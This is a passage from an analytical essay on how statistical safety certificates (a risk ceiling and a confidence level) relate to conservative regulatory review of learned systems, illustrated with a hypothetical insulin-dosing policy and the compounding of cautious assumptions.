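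In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser described how caution was hidden in the EPA's estimates of cancer risk. Scientists made a series of cautious assumptions, and the officials who set policy usually saw only the resulting upper bound, not the most likely figure or the range of plausible ones. The technical estimate therefore included decisions about how cautious to be, which are partly political. A stated δ avoids some of this problem because officials can see it and argue about it.

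A published number can still suggest more assurance than the evidence supports. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system whose limit is one failure in a billion operating hours, a standard borrowed from aviation. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. They do not give the result, but the formula is

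n ≥ ln(1/0.01) / 2(10⁻⁹)²

which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, even if the system never fails. At a million test images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. They present the example as a proof of concept, and no real system has been through it. A certificate with these two numbers on it would look as strict as an aircraft standard, although nobody could have carried out the test. But because the scheme states both numbers, an auditor can find the problem with one line of arithmetic. If the authority had asked only for "very high reliability", the problem would have been harder to see.

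Levy and Perl use δ for the acceptable failure rate, which is the risk ceiling, and 1 − α for the confidence level. An official used to Seldonian papers could mistake their δ for the chance of a wrong certificate. A regulator that adopted such a rule would do better to describe both numbers in words.

Someone must also have the authority to choose the numbers. In a Seldonian algorithm, the user chooses them, which is reasonable for a doctor adjusting one patient's treatment. But a company seeking approval benefits from a high ceiling and a low confidence level. Levy and Perl therefore say that a public authority must set the acceptable failure rate, and that engineering alone cannot determine it. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects society's decision about how many accidents to accept for faster travel. They do not say how the authority should choose the rate.

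Even with a legitimate ceiling and δ, the definition of harm still involves some value judgements. Thomas and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a small increase in mildly low blood sugar would be acceptable if the time with high blood sugar fell significantly. The insulin regulator's definition excludes mild lows. If the regulator had set the threshold at 70 mg/dL instead of 54, the same trial would probably have shown many more than four bad days, and the policy could have failed at the same ceiling and confidence level.

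The fourth premise holds for the caution that δ controls. To convey the rest of the caution, the regulator would also have to publish its margins and its definition of harm.

### How cautious choices multiply

Some critics think the usual demand for conservatism already goes too far. Nichols and Zeckhauser's central example is a risk calculated by multiplying five independent factors. If assessors set each factor at twice its expected value, the result is 32 (2⁵) times the expected risk. Each choice looks modest, but the combined estimate is implausible. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, experts considered only two values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

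The same thing could happen if the insulin regulator added a separate margin for every doubt. Suppose the best estimate of the risk is 0.2%, but it could be wrong because of sampling error, sensor errors or the difference between the trial and everyday life. For each source of error, the regulator is 95% sure that it multiplies the risk by no more than 2. For simplicity, assume that the three multipliers are independent and log-normal, each with a median of 1.

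| What the regulator compares with the 1% ceiling | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mean risk | 0.26% | Passes |
| A 95% bound on the three factors together | 0.66% | Passes |
| The product of three separate 95% bounds | 1.6% | Fails |

Multiplying the three bounds gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the best estimate, while the 95% bound on all three together is only 2^√3, or about 3.3 times. As with the radiation doses in the previous section, the product corresponds to a confidence level that nobody chose, here 99.8%. Using it as the bound would mean rejecting this policy even though the true risk has only a 1.4% chance of being above the ceiling.

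If the present treatment causes severe lows on 0.5% of days, the refusal does harm. Among 1,000 patients, keeping the present treatment for another year would cause about 870 more days with severe lows than the new policy would on average.

Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that such mistakes are especially likely when a new product competes with an old one, because someone must prove the new product safe, while the old one stays in use until someone proves it dangerous. They also compare two chemicals. Chemical A has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000, so its overall risk is 1 in 20,000. Someone who looks only at the worst case chooses A and doubles the probability of cancer. *Conformal Policy Control* raises a related problem in machine learning, that too much conservatism discourages exploration.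 A learner that never tries anything new cannot collect the data that would show a better policy to be safe.

They recommend using the mean risk. If people particularly dread a certain harm, they argue, the government should put more weight on preventing it and not change the estimate. For the insulin regulator, this would mean openly lowering the 1% ceiling instead of making the assumptions more conservative.

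In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration defends conservative assessment against the view, then common in Congress, that experts are generally overcautious. The director writes that newer environmental threats are often as serious as the old, visible ones, such as rivers that caught fire, but harder to measure. A wide range of estimates is therefore no reason to assume that the true risk is near the low end.

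The calculation above also assumes that the three factors are independent, but hard exercise, for example, might both cause low blood sugar and make a sensor less accurate. If all three factors always rose and fell together, the correct 95% bound would be exactly 8 times the best estimate, and the regulator would be right to reject the policy. Assessors can also overlook a factor. Extra caution about the listed factors may then make up for the missing one, though nobody can tell by how much.

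The insulin regulator would probably do best to choose one confidence level for all the listed uncertainties together and state how it expects them to be related. This would prevent accidental compounding without giving up caution. Experts would then have to judge the size of each factor, so the result would no longer be a purely statistical certificate like those a Seldonian algorithm can produce.

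### What the insulin regulator would still ask for

Each of the first four premises is partly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A ceiling and a confidence level set exactly how cautious an applicant must be about sampling error. Regulators mean more than that by a conservative demonstration, so the two numbers can be part of one but cannot replace it.

For the insulin policy, the certificate would settle the following points:

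- A policy with a risk above 1% among patients like those in the trial had at most a 5% chance of passing.
- The trial was large enough for that claim, which anyone with the records can check.
- The company met a standard that it did not choose after seeing the results.

The regulator would still have reason to ask for:

- **Results for different groups of patients.** If 50 of the patients had kidney disease and three of the four severe days were theirs, the estimated risk for that group would be 6%.
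- **Evidence about other harms**, especially high blood sugar, which the policy could increase while meeting its ceiling.
- **A comparison with the present treatment**, to find out whether refusing the policy would protect patients.
- **A record of every attempt**, including earlier versions and abandoned trials.
- **An analysis of possible faults**, such as the clock error, and a fixed maximum dose that the learned policy cannot override.
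- **A plan for unusual conditions.** Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that switches a system to a safe fallback when it leaves the conditions the certificate covers. The insulin calculator could return to the doctor's settings if a sensor failed or the patient became ill.
- **A plan for updates.** Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever the developer makes a material change.

Updates would be a particular problem if the calculator kept learning from each patient, as Thomas and colleagues envisage. The regulator would then have no single policy to approve and would have to approve the learning algorithm instead, which is what the Seldonian guarantee applies to. But with 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, up to 500 on average could receive a calculator above the ceiling, so the regulator would also have to ask how quickly the company could find those patients and return them to their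 previous settings.
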